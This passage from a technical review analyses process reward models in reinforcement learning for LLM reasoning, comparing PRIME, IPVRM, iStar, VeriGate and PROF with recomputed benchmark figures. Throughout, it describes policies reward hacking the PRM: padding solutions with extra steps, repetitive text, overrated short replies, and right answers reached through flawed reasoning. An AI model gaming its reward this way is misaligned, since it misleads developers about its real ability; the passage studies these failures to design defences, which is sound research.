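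ProcessBench scores would not have predicted the gain on GSM8K. After three rounds of PRISM training, the PRM found the first mistake in 72.6% of faulty MATH solutions, up from 67.0%, but accepted only 82.0% of correct ones, down from 91.1%. As a result, F1 on MATH barely changed, going from 77.2 to 77.0. On the benchmark's two olympiad-level parts, F1 fell by one to two points.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how training combines the step scores. The proof that false negatives do little harm applies to selection, where rejecting an answer only means drawing another sample. PURE uses the minimum step score, so false negatives are more likely to penalize long solutions. If the errors were independent, the original PRM would reject at least one step in 41% of correct twelve-step solutions, compared with 80% at PRISM's error rate. PRISM could therefore strengthen the incentive to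 write short replies when used with min-form credit assignment. Its new negative examples would also not cover the sentence that the policy repeated in Tiwari and colleagues' run, because an announcement that a solution will follow is not out of place as a first step.

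## Reward models that are updated during training

The PRMs in the runs described so far kept the same weights while the policy changed. Once a policy found text that the PRM overrated, it could keep producing that text. One remedy is to retrain the PRM on the policy's newest responses. If "Thank you." earns a high score in one batch, the PRM can learn from that batch that such replies don't lead to right answers, and score them lower in the next.

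Retraining the reward model requires new labels for every batch. Human labelling is too slow for this, and Math-Shepherd's method needs 80 extra continuations for a ten-step solution. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes PRIME, which needs no step labels. PRIME trains its reward model only on whether each final answer was right, but the model gives a reward for every token.

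### Token rewards from answer labels

PRIME builds on a result by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. They start with two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference model π_ref, stays fixed, and the other, π_φ, becomes the reward model. The reward for a whole response is

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)}$$

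The logistic function converts this reward into a predicted probability that the answer is correct, σ(r_φ(y)), and the cross-entropy loss compares that probability with the checker's verdict. The reward model therefore learns to assign correct responses a higher probability than the reference model does, and incorrect responses a lower one.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

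$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}$$

These terms are the implicit rewards. To interpret them, let V_t be their sum up to token t. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$V_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid q,\, y_{\le t})}\big[e^{\,r_\phi(y)/\beta}\big]$$

The proof starts with the exponential, which equals π_φ(y)/π_ref(y). This is the ratio for the text so far times the ratio for the continuation. Averaging the second ratio over the reference model's continuations gives the sum of π_φ's probabilities for all possible continuations, which is 1. Only the first ratio remains, and β times its logarithm is V_t.

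V_t is thus an average of the final reward over the ways the reference model might finish the response, weighted toward high rewards. Each token's reward is the change in this average, much like the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues.

The parameter β sets how much extra weight high rewards get. For fixed final rewards, a large β gives the ordinary average, like Math-Shepherd's soft label, and a β near zero gives the maximum, like Math-Shepherd's hard label. Yuan and colleagues used 0.05, which is close to the maximum. Suppose the final reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference model succeeds from a given step 5% of the time, V_t is 0.05 × ln(0.05e²⁰ + 0.95) ≈ 0.85. At a 50% success rate, it is 0.97. A step that raises the chance of success from 5% to 50% therefore gets a reward of only 0.12, while a mistake that lowers it from 50% to zero gets about −0.97.

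The method did well in best-of-N selection on MATH for the amount of computation it needed. Yuan and colleagues trained a reward model on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, and used it to choose among up to 64 solutions from each of three language models. Average accuracy was 48.4% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.4% with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of right and wrong responses. Their own version of Math-Shepherd reached 47.8%, but building it took about 39 times as much computation as building the cross-entropy version. Further training on step labels didn't improve the results.

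However, much of this ability was already in the starting model. Without any reward training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 45.8% when it ranked solutions by its own token probabilities, compared with an average of 39.1% for a single solution. That difference is more than half of the total gain.

### One update in PRIME

In PRIME, the policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as the same network, so every token reward is zero at first. In each update, the policy generates several responses per problem (four in the main runs) and the checker marks their answers. A filter selects problems by their share of correct answers. The reward and reference models process the remaining responses to compute the token rewards. The checker's marks on the same responses then train the reward model, and PPO's clipped loss updates the policy.

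The token rewards are computed before the reward model is updated, so they come from a version that is one update behind. Recomputing them after the update made the reward model more accurate but left the policy's results about the same, so Cui and colleagues skip the recomputation.

The advantage has an outcome part and a token part, each with a leave-one-out baseline. With K responses and no discounting, it is

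$$A_{i,t} = r_o(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_o(y_j) + \sum_{s \ge t}\big(r_\phi(y_{i,s}) - b_i\big), \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\frac{r_\phi(y_j)}{|y_j|}$$

Here r_o is the checker's reward, |y_j| is the length of response j in tokens, and b_i is the average token reward in the other responses. The token part uses sum-form credit assignment.

In the fraction problem from the first section, 5x = 6x − 14 and the answer is 14. This example assumes that one of four responses is right and that a wrong one contains 5x = 6x − 7 and the answer 7. The table shows the sum of the token rewards within each step, with β = 0.05 and b_i left out.

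| Step | Log-probability, reward model | Log-probability, reference | Step reward | Return from token rewards | Advantage at start of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct set-up | −10 | −12 | 0.10 | −0.60 | −0.93 |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | −30 | −18 | −0.60 | −0.70 | −1.03 |
| x = 7 | −8 | −6 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.43 |

The outcome part is 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33 for every token. The token part adds most of its penalty to tokens up to the mistake and little to those after it, which resembles PURE's min-form returns. The whole response has a reward of −0.60, or a predicted 35% chance of being right. The checker marks the response wrong, so the next training step lowers that prediction.

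The baseline b_i has the same flaw as the baseline that the PURE team rejected, because the formula subtracts it once for every remaining token. Both models predict repeated text with near certainty, so its log-ratio is close to zero. If the other responses average −0.001 per token, 500 tokens of repetition raise the advantage of earlier tokens by 0.5. If their average is positive, repetition lowers that advantage instead.

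Updating the reward model can correct only the exploits that the checker rejects. If a highly repetitive response ends with the right answer, as in PURE's run with doubled step rewards, PRIME labels the response correct and trains its reward model to favour it.

### Accuracy and speed

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 worked examples, then trained it on mathematics and coding problems using four algorithms, with and without PRIME's token rewards. The table shows average accuracy after 240 updates on five mathematics and two coding benchmarks, recomputed from the individual scores.

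| Algorithm | Checked answers only (%) | With PRIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

The paper gives an average of 36.9% for RLOO without PRIME, but the seven scores average 38.1%, so PRIME's gain is 2.9 points, not 4.1. PRIME improved the average with all four algorithms. This is better evidence than any single comparison, although there is only one result per setting. In a longer RLOO comparison of 800 updates, PRIME led by 3.7 points.

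PRIME combined with RLOO needed 40% as many updates as RLOO alone to reach the same share of correct answers in training. Each update took 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531), so the total time was about half. Both comparisons are based on accuracy on training problems, and accuracy on new problems may not improve at the same rate.

A larger reward model didn't help. A Qwen2.5-7B policy reached average accuracies of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% with reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively.

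The main model, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, averaged 48.9% on the five mathematics benchmarks after 592 updates, up from 32.2% before reinforcement learning. The PURE team used this model for comparison with its own. The 48.9% score depends on the checked answers and the training data as well as the token rewards, so the comparisons in the table are better evidence about PRIME itself.

### Frozen and updated reward models

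To test whether updating the reward model matters, Cui and colleagues trained a separate one, EurusPRM, on 500,000 extra responses from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They ran PRIME with EurusPRM frozen, with EurusPRM updated, and with the reward model starting as usual from an untrained copy of the policy. During training, they paired right and wrong responses and measured how often the reward model scored the right one higher.

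The frozen model was accurate at first but got worse as the policy changed, while both updated models became more accurate. The policy also learned better when EurusPRM was updated. The untrained copy gave much better results than EurusPRM, even though it started with no reward training. Cui and colleagues suggest that the copy fits the policy's responses better because it has learned only from them. They publish these results as curves, without exact figures.

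The pairs may have become harder to judge as the policy improved, but that can't fully explain the frozen model's decline, because the updated models improved over the same period. The result is good evidence that a frozen reward model becomes outdated, but weaker evidence about step scores, because the accuracy measure uses only the reward for whole responses.

The experiment also doesn't show that updating the reward model prevents the collapses seen with PURE. In every PRIME run, an answer checker provides part of the policy's reward on every problem. Training in the PURE experiments was stable under those conditions, even with summed scores from a frozen PRM. A stricter test would use the checker's labels only to update the reward model and would train the policy on the token rewards alone.

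Updating the reward model can also hurt training. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B with a variant of the implicit reward model. When they updated the reward model without further precautions, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model.

They attribute this to unbalanced labels, since easy problems produce mostly right answers and hard ones mostly wrong answers. One fix weights each right response by the problem's share of wrong answers, and each wrong response by its share of right answers. If three of four responses are right, each right one has a weight of 0.25 and the wrong one has 0.75, so both groups have the same total weight. The other fix shifts the reward model's decision threshold according to the problem's success rate. Either fix stabilised training, and the two together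 worked best.

The unbalanced update was less harmful on Qwen3-0.6B. The policy averaged 15.4% with it, 16.7% with both fixes, and 14.5% when trained on checked answers alone. PRIME's updates worked without these fixes, so whether an update helps seems to depend on the model and the training settings.

### Whole-response training, partial-response use

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* also criticises the implicit reward itself. The loss depends only on the total for a finished response, but reinforcement learning uses the separate term for each token. Many ways of dividing the total among the tokens fit the same label.

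Suppose a correct response has 1,000 tokens and the reward model gives it a 90% chance of being correct. This requires a reward of about 2.2, so with β = 0.05 the log-ratio must total 44. The reward model can reach that total by making every token about 4.5% more likely, by making large changes to the probabilities of a few tokens that determine the mathematical result, or by raising the probability of a formatting style that is common in correct answers.

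The proof by Yuan and colleagues doesn't rule this out. Their equation holds for any two language models, trained or not, because it only relates V_t to the reward model's own scores for finished responses. If those scores were correct for every possible response, the token terms would be correct too. But training on a handful of responses per problem leaves most of them undetermined.

The paper's alternative, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), applies the answer label to every prefix, meaning the response up to each token. Its score for a prefix is the average log-ratio per token:

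$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid q, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid q, y_{<i})}$$

Training pushes this score above a margin at every point in a correct response and below the negative of that margin at every point in an incorrect one. A prefix that appears in both correct and incorrect responses gets both labels, so its score should reflect how often it leads to success. The labels are noisy because a prefix containing a mistake counts as correct if the response later recovers.

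The next table compares the two kinds of reward model. The ProcessBench columns give F1 for finding mistakes. The other columns give average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning. Every run used checked answers.

| Starting model | ProcessBench, whole-response training | ProcessBench, IPVRM | Answers only (%) | PRIME (%) | Answers and IPVRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
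| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

IPVRM was better at finding mistakes on all four models, while on three of them the two kinds of reward model were nearly equal at choosing among finished answers. This supports the criticism, because training on whole responses should be enough for judging whole responses.

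The table also includes results for PRIME from a competing method's paper. PRIME beat training on answers alone by 0.7 and 0.9 points on the Qwen models but fell behind it by 0.3 and 0.6 points on the Llama models. These results come from one run per setting, with a different training setup from PRIME's original paper, but they suggest that PRIME's larger gains don't carry over to every model.

Even with IPVRM, individual token rewards remained poor predictors of whether the final answer was correct. The team took 2,500 possible next tokens, let the policy finish the response after each one and checked the answer. The correlation between a token's reward and the answer's correctness was only 0.02. This is unsurprising, since one token rarely decides a solution and each token got only one continuation. The team describes the token reward as a local training signal, not an estimate of the final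 result.

### Do the token rewards add information?

One objection to PRIME is that its reward model learns from the same answer labels as outcome-only training. The usual reply is that token rewards spread this information better by showing which parts of a response deserve credit.

The algebra supports only part of this reply. In the REINFORCE version of PRIME, which has no baseline, the return at token t is

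$$r_o(y) + \sum_{s\ge t} r_\phi(y_s) = r_o(y) + r_\phi(y) - V_{t-1}$$

V_{t−1} depends only on text written before token t, so subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged. On average, the token rewards therefore change the policy in the same direction as one extra reward, r_φ(y), for the whole response. Spreading that reward over the tokens can reduce noise, but it does not change the policy's training objective.

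An experiment by Cui and colleagues helps separate the two effects. Average accuracy was 36.0% with plain REINFORCE, 36.7% with V_{t−1} used only as a baseline (a return of r_o(y) − V_{t−1}), and 37.8% with the full token rewards. The last two versions differ only by r_φ(y), which is the same for every token in a response, so the higher accuracy of the full version can't come from differences in credit between tokens. It could come from the extra reward itself, or from a better match in scale, because V is measured in log-odds while r_o is 0 or 1. Putting all of r_φ(y) on the last token would show how much spreading it across tokens contributes.

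The extra reward can still be useful because the reward model has learned from earlier batches and other problems. It can score one correct response above another if the reasoning in the first resembles text that usually led to correct answers. This gives the current update new information, even though all of it came from answer labels and the model's existing knowledge.

Cui and colleagues also describe PRIME as potential-based reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged if the potential is zero at the end of a response. PRIME's potential there is r_φ(y) instead, so an error in the reward model can change which policy is best, at least until an update corrects it.

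### Agents that act over many turns

iStar, a method by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapts the approach to agents, which take a series of actions and see the result of each one. It gives one reward per action instead of one per token:

$$r_\phi(a_t) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, q)}$$

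Here a_t is the agent's reasoning and action at turn t, o_{1:t} is everything it has observed so far, and π_old is the latest version of the policy before the update. The reward model learns with DPO from pairs of better and worse episodes, so iStar also works when outcomes are graded on a scale instead of marked right or wrong.

iStar calculates an action's advantage by adding a normalised episode reward to the action's own normalised reward. Unlike PRIME, it does not add the rewards of later actions, so extra turns cannot raise the credit given to earlier ones. The previous section's argument about sums also doesn't apply, and the action rewards can change the direction of the expected update.

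Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The policies were 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the mean over three seeds and the reported spread.

| Method | WebShop success (%) | VisualSokoban success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcomes only | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | – |
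| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

GiGPO compares actions taken from identical states and needs no reward model. iStar's gains over outcome rewards are large compared with the spread between seeds, but its lead over GiGPO on WebShop is not. In a test with one seed, replacing the action rewards with token rewards lowered iStar's success on WebShop from 89.1% to 82.0%. The team attributes the drop to token rewards adding too much noise in long episodes.

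The third test, SOTOPIA, has no answer checker. Agents with private goals talk to each other, and GPT-4o scores them from 0 to 10 on how well they meet those goals. In hard scenarios, the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16. These are relative gains of about 2% and 7%, but Liu and colleagues report them as 14% and 48%. When outcome labels come from a model instead of a checker, the updated reward model can also learn that model's mistakes.

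### Updating verifiers that write their judgements

Generative PRMs take more resources to keep up to date. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* notes that they need long outputs to judge each response, and that preparing their training data takes further resources. An implicit reward model processes each response only once, and its labels come directly from the checker.

A policy can also serve as its own verifier. Zheng and colleagues describe self-rewarding language models, which write and judge their own reasoning steps, so the judge changes whenever the policy does. But without outside labels, nothing ensures that the judge becomes more accurate. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* cites a 2026 study by He and colleagues of rewards based on a model's own outputs or confidence. In that study, early gains often turned into losses when the model was confident about wrong answers.

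## Limiting step rewards by checked answers

Retraining a reward model on every batch, as PRIME does, takes more computation and can go wrong. Alternatives are to train reasoning without any learned reward model, or to keep a fixed PRM and use the answer checker's results to limit when the PRM's scores count.

### DeepSeek's case against PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of training a widely used reasoning model, lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is difficult, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek found PRMs good at ranking finished answers, but their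 benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the extra computation.

Some models split or merged their steps to gain reward, which supports the first reason. The third is harder to assess because DeepSeek gives no scores or training curves for its PRM runs. Its published example of reward hacking involves a reward model for helpfulness. As the reward from that model rose, the policy got worse at problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in its final training stage. It also cautions that its failures do not show that PRMs can't work.

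A stronger argument is that training went well without a PRM. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier version of the model, received rewards only for correct answers and for following the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Sparse rewards are less of a problem for a strong starting model. DeepSeek used 16 responses per question, so a policy that solves a problem 15.6% of the time would get all 16 wrong only about 7% of the time.

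The same approach failed to improve DeepSeek's smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, on AIME. Most PRM experiments use policies closer to this size, so DeepSeek's verdict may not apply to such models.

### What developers reported in 2026

Three technical reports from 2026 describe similar choices. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses rule-based checkers and test cases wherever they can verify the result. For other tasks, the policy also serves as a generative reward model that judges responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well.

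*GLM-5* (2026), on another large Chinese model, describes right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics, science, code and tool use. For general conversation, its developers combine rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. They consider outcome models more open to reward hacking, and generative models more robust but noisier. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), from the software company JetBrains, describes training only on prompts whose answers a program can check, so that errors in a reward model cannot dominate the updates.

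None of these descriptions includes a PRM that scores reasoning steps. But three reports cannot represent all developers, and some developers do reward agents at each step for simple properties, such as correctly formatted tool calls.

DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 also get a signal for every token in another way, called on-policy distillation. The policy writes a response, and a teacher model trained earlier on the relevant skill computes how likely it would have been to write each token. In GLM-5, a token's advantage is

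$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}$$

The training signal raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the policy does. This signal, summed over each response and averaged over the policy's own responses, equals minus the KL divergence from the teacher. The average is therefore at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the policy matches the teacher. As a result, the policy can't increase its reward without limit by padding its responses. However, it can inherit the teacher's flaws, and the developers must first train the teacher by other means.

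### VeriGate: step rewards only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* uses the PRM only when checked answers give no useful signal. The policy writes eight responses to each problem. If some are right and some are wrong, the update is ordinary GRPO, without step scores. If all eight are wrong, the step scores determine the update. If all eight are right, the PRM stays off because the policy can already solve the problem.

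This last case is common. Before training, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters got no right answer on 45.6% of MATH problems, and one with 7 billion got none on 41.7%. After one epoch of GRPO, these shares were still 39.9% and 39.3%.

When the gate opens, VeriGate first adds up the PRM's scores from each step to the end of the response:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step k in response i, and $S_i$ is the number of steps. VeriGate then compares this future sum with those of all other steps in the group:

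$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

The mean $\bar c$ and the standard deviation σ(c) cover every step of all eight responses. All tokens in a step get the same advantage.

VeriGate adds up raw step scores between 0 and 1, whereas DeepSeekMath normalises the scores first. In VeriGate, padding a solution with extra steps therefore raises the sum of future scores for each earlier step.

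### What the robustness proof leaves out

The paper proves that the advantages don't change if every future sum c for a problem becomes ac + b, where a is positive. Subtracting the mean removes b, and dividing by the standard deviation removes a. The team concludes that VeriGate rules out a common class of reward hacking, in which a style of writing raises or rescales the rewards of all responses to a problem equally.

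The proof doesn't cover text that raises the reward of some responses more than others, and policies usually learn to exploit a PRM by producing such text. The proof also applies to future sums, not to the step scores themselves. If the PRM overrates every step of a ten-step response by 0.1, the future sum is 1.0 too high at the first step but only 0.1 too high at the last, so even a uniform error in the step scores can change the advantages.

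The simplest unprotected case is a group whose responses differ in length. Suppose a group has two wrong responses, one with six steps and one with three, and the PRM scores every step 0.8. The mean future sum is 2.4. The table leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which doesn't change any signs.

| Step | Future sum, six steps | Advantage, six steps | Future sum, three steps | Advantage, three steps |
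|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | +2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | +1.6 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 3.2 | +0.8 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0 | – | – |
| 5 | 1.6 | −0.8 | – | – |
| 6 | 0.8 | −1.6 | – | – |

The PRM rates all the steps equally, but only the longer response has any positive advantages. Even if one of its six steps scored only 0.3, its first step would have a future sum of at least 4.3. With DeepSeekMath's order of operations, all the normalised step rewards in the original example would be zero, so length would make no difference.

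The gate limits this incentive to problems on which every response fails. But the same network answers all the problems, so padding learned on unsolved problems could spread to others. The gate also opens more often if accuracy falls.

The paper doesn't report how long VeriGate's responses became, so it is unclear whether they were padded. The smaller policy could write at most 512 tokens, which limited how much it could pad.

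### How much the gate helped

The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with and without the gate, using the same Qwen PRM that Tiwari and colleagues' policy had exploited. The PRM-as-outcome runs multiply the step scores to get one reward per response. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The table's average also covers AIME24, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, and is recomputed from the six scores.

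| Training signal | AMC | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked answers, GRPO | 15.1 | 71.1 | 39.8 | 24.8 |
| Checked answers, Dr. GRPO | 15.7 | 71.8 | 44.4 | 26.6 |
| PRM-as-outcome, no gate | 3.6 | 31.2 | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| PRM-as-outcome, with gate | 25.3 | 71.0 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| Future sums, no gate | 7.2 | 67.7 | 34.0 | 21.7 |
| Separate step scores, with gate | 21.7 | 70.9 | 38.4 | 25.3 |
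| VeriGate | 27.7 | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the gate, which raises the average by 16.7 points for PRM-as-outcome and 6.1 points for future sums. Both methods do worse than checked answers alone if the gate is removed. When both use the gate, step-level credit beats a single score per response by only 1.1 points.

VeriGate's advantage over checked answers is less certain. With AMC left out of the average, Dr. GRPO scores 28.8% and VeriGate 27.8%. The paper gives one result per setting, so readers can't tell how much of any gap comes from the random seed.

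The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% for the two policy sizes are averages of relative changes. In percentage points, average accuracy rose by 3.0 for the smaller policy and 1.6 for the larger one. The larger policy's biggest relative gain is 50% on AIME24, where right answers rose from two to three out of 30.

The team also seems to have tested the larger policy on only 300 questions each from GSM8K, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, because a score such as 61.67% on MATH-500 is impossible with all 500 questions. If so, VeriGate got 12 more right answers than GRPO out of 1,285 questions, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. The GRPO baseline was also weak, scoring 61.7% on MATH-500. In the PURE experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.4% before any training, though with greedy decoding.

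PRM-as-outcome without a gate sometimes did better than in the table. For the larger policy, it averaged 40.9%, against 42.0% for GRPO. The team trained only small added matrices in that model, which may have limited the loss of accuracy. With Math-Shepherd's weaker PRM, the smaller policy reached 36.2% on MATH-500 instead of 14.2%.

The team also trained the smaller policy only on 2,969 hard MATH problems that it still failed on every attempt after an epoch of GRPO. PRM-as-outcome then averaged 23.4%, VeriGate 24.7% and GRPO 14.9%. Step scores can therefore help when right answers are rare, even if they are reduced to one number for the whole response.

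The paper also tests a version without a gate, which adds the reward for a correct answer to every step. Increasing the weight of this reward brought no consistent gain, but this is a weak test of mixing step and answer rewards. If each step is credited with its own reward plus all later ones, as in VeriGate, the first step of a correct ten-step solution gets the answer reward ten times. The answer reward itself then encourages padding solutions with extra steps. PURE avoids this by adding the answer reward once, at the end.

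### Scoring the policies with a second PRM

A policy that has learned to exploit one PRM's errors may not get inflated scores from another. VeriGate therefore scored its trained policies with both the Qwen PRM used in training and Math-Shepherd's PRM, which was not used in training.

| Policy trained with | Qwen PRM score | Math-Shepherd score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM-as-outcome | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
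| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The drop from 0.51 to 0.03 is good evidence that the PRM-as-outcome policy had learned to exploit the Qwen PRM. It also suggests that a team could check for such exploitation during training by watching whether the scores from two PRMs diverge, which requires no known answers.

*VeriGate* interprets its policy's higher Math-Shepherd score as a sign of better reasoning. Accuracy does not support this, since both policies get almost the same share of answers right. Response length may explain part of the gap in scores if each score is the product of a response's step scores, as in the paper's other measurements. If every step scores 0.75, a seven-step response gets 0.13 and a twelve-step response gets 0.03.

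### PROF: using the PRM to select training examples

A gate like VeriGate's still gives full reward to a response that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of which is counterfeit. The model is asked for the smallest number of balance weighings that can identify the counterfeit. It weighs the two lightest coins against the two heaviest and draws conclusions from which side is heavier, although the two pairs would differ in weight even if every coin were genuine. It still gives the correct answer, two weighings.

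Such cases are common before reinforcement learning. Claude, Anthropic's language model, found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of the correct responses in a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ye and colleagues describe the effect on training with the approximation

$$\mathbb{E}[r] \approx \alpha + \varepsilon(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the share of responses with valid reasoning and ε is the chance that flawed reasoning leads to a right answer. By this formula, more valid reasoning always raises the reward, so training on checked answers still favours it. But the policy can also raise the reward by increasing ε, which means getting better at reaching right answers through bad reasoning.

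Their method, the Process Consistency Filter (PROF), uses the PRM to choose which responses the policy trains on. In the main runs, the policy writes eight responses to a problem and trains on four of them, with right and wrong answers as evenly balanced as possible. Among the right answers, PROF keeps those with the highest average step scores. It ranks right answers with only one step, or with 30 or more, below all others. One version, PROF-POS, picks the wrong answers at random, while PROF-BOTH is meant to keep the wrong answers with the lowest step scores. (The published pseudocode appears to keep the highest-scoring ones instead, because it reverses the sign twice.)

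The selected responses get ordinary GRPO rewards based only on their answers. If six of eight are right, PROF keeps the two best-scoring right answers and two wrong ones. If only one or two are right, it keeps all the right ones, so under PROF-POS the PRM has no effect on that group. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero under either version. VeriGate uses its PRM only in this last case, so the two methods use step scores for different problems.

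### Filtering compared with adding the scores

Ye and colleagues compared PROF with a blend that adds the average step score, weighted by 0.8, to the answer reward. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per question.

| Starting model | Answers only (%) | Blend (%) | PROF-POS (%) | PROF-BOTH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
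| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.4 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The blended reward did worse than rewarding correct answers alone on all three models, although every problem had a known answer. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, responses became longer and more repetitive, which raised the average step score. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell towards zero.

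The blend's weights alone don't explain this failure, because a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and a step-score bonus of at most 0.8 can't lift a wrong answer above a right one. But when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, small differences in step scores determine the whole update, as in one of the *ScalePRM* runs. With four responses per problem, the number used for GRPO, this happens 41% of the time on a problem that the policy solves 80% of the time. PROF and VeriGate don't use the PRM in all-right groups.

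PROF-POS beat rewarding answers alone on all three models, but on Qwen2.5-Math-7B its lead came entirely from the 30 questions of AIME24. PROF-BOTH had a clearer lead on that model but did worse than rewarding answers alone on Llama. Ye and colleagues suggest that PROF-POS is safer when the PRM is less reliable, because it does not use the PRM to select among wrong answers.

PROF also sampled eight responses per problem while the GRPO baseline sampled four, which could explain some of the gain. Two tests suggest that the filter itself helps. Choosing the same number of responses at random, while still balancing right and wrong answers, was only slightly better than GRPO. RAFT++, which trains only on right answers, averaged 37.8% accuracy when it used all eight responses and 39.3% when it used four selected by PROF.

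PROF worked almost as well with Skywork 1.5B, the PRM that Tiwari and colleagues had exploited with a 100-token string. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PROF-POS averaged 51.0% and PROF-BOTH 50.5% with this PRM, compared with 47.5% for the blend.

Filtering by the average step score gave 51.7%, compared with 50.9% for the minimum and 50.6% for the sum. Most of the average's lead comes from AMC23, so this is weak evidence against the minimum. The comparison also concerns how to select responses, whereas PURE uses the minimum to assign credit to individual steps.

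### Filtering still creates an incentive

PROF reduces the pressure to raise the PRM's scores but does not remove it. The policy trains more often on correct responses with high PRM scores, so whatever raises those scores becomes more common. The gain from a higher score is limited, because it does not increase a response's reward once PROF has selected it.

A more selective filter increases the pressure toward reward hacking. Ye and colleagues kept four responses from groups of 4, 8, 12 or 16. Accuracy rose and then fell as the groups grew, which they describe as a trade-off between better reasoning and reward hacking. With PROF-POS, accuracy kept improving up to groups of 12.

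PROF had a modest effect on reasoning quality. When it removed the lower-scoring half of the correct responses in the initial sample, it removed 65.9% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with about 50% for a random choice. This lowered the share with flawed reasoning from 26.3% to about 18%.

Claude found flaws in 8% of the trained GRPO policy's correct test responses and 6% of the trained PROF policy's. The initial 26.3% may come from different problems, but the comparison suggests that training on checked answers alone removed most of the flawed reasoning. Ye and colleagues also restarted solutions from intermediate steps on problems that both policies had solved. Continuations from PROF's steps reached the right answer 9% to 37% more often, depending on the benchmark.

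### The designs compared

The table lists the main ways to combine step scores with checked answers, including those from earlier sections.

| Design | What the PRM decides | Known answers needed | Exploit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked answers only | Nothing | All problems | Right answers reached by bad reasoning |
| PRM-as-outcome alone | The whole reward | None | Any text that the PRM overrates |
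| Blend of average step score and answer reward | Part of every reward, and all differences within all-right or all-wrong groups | All problems | Wordy or repetitive steps |
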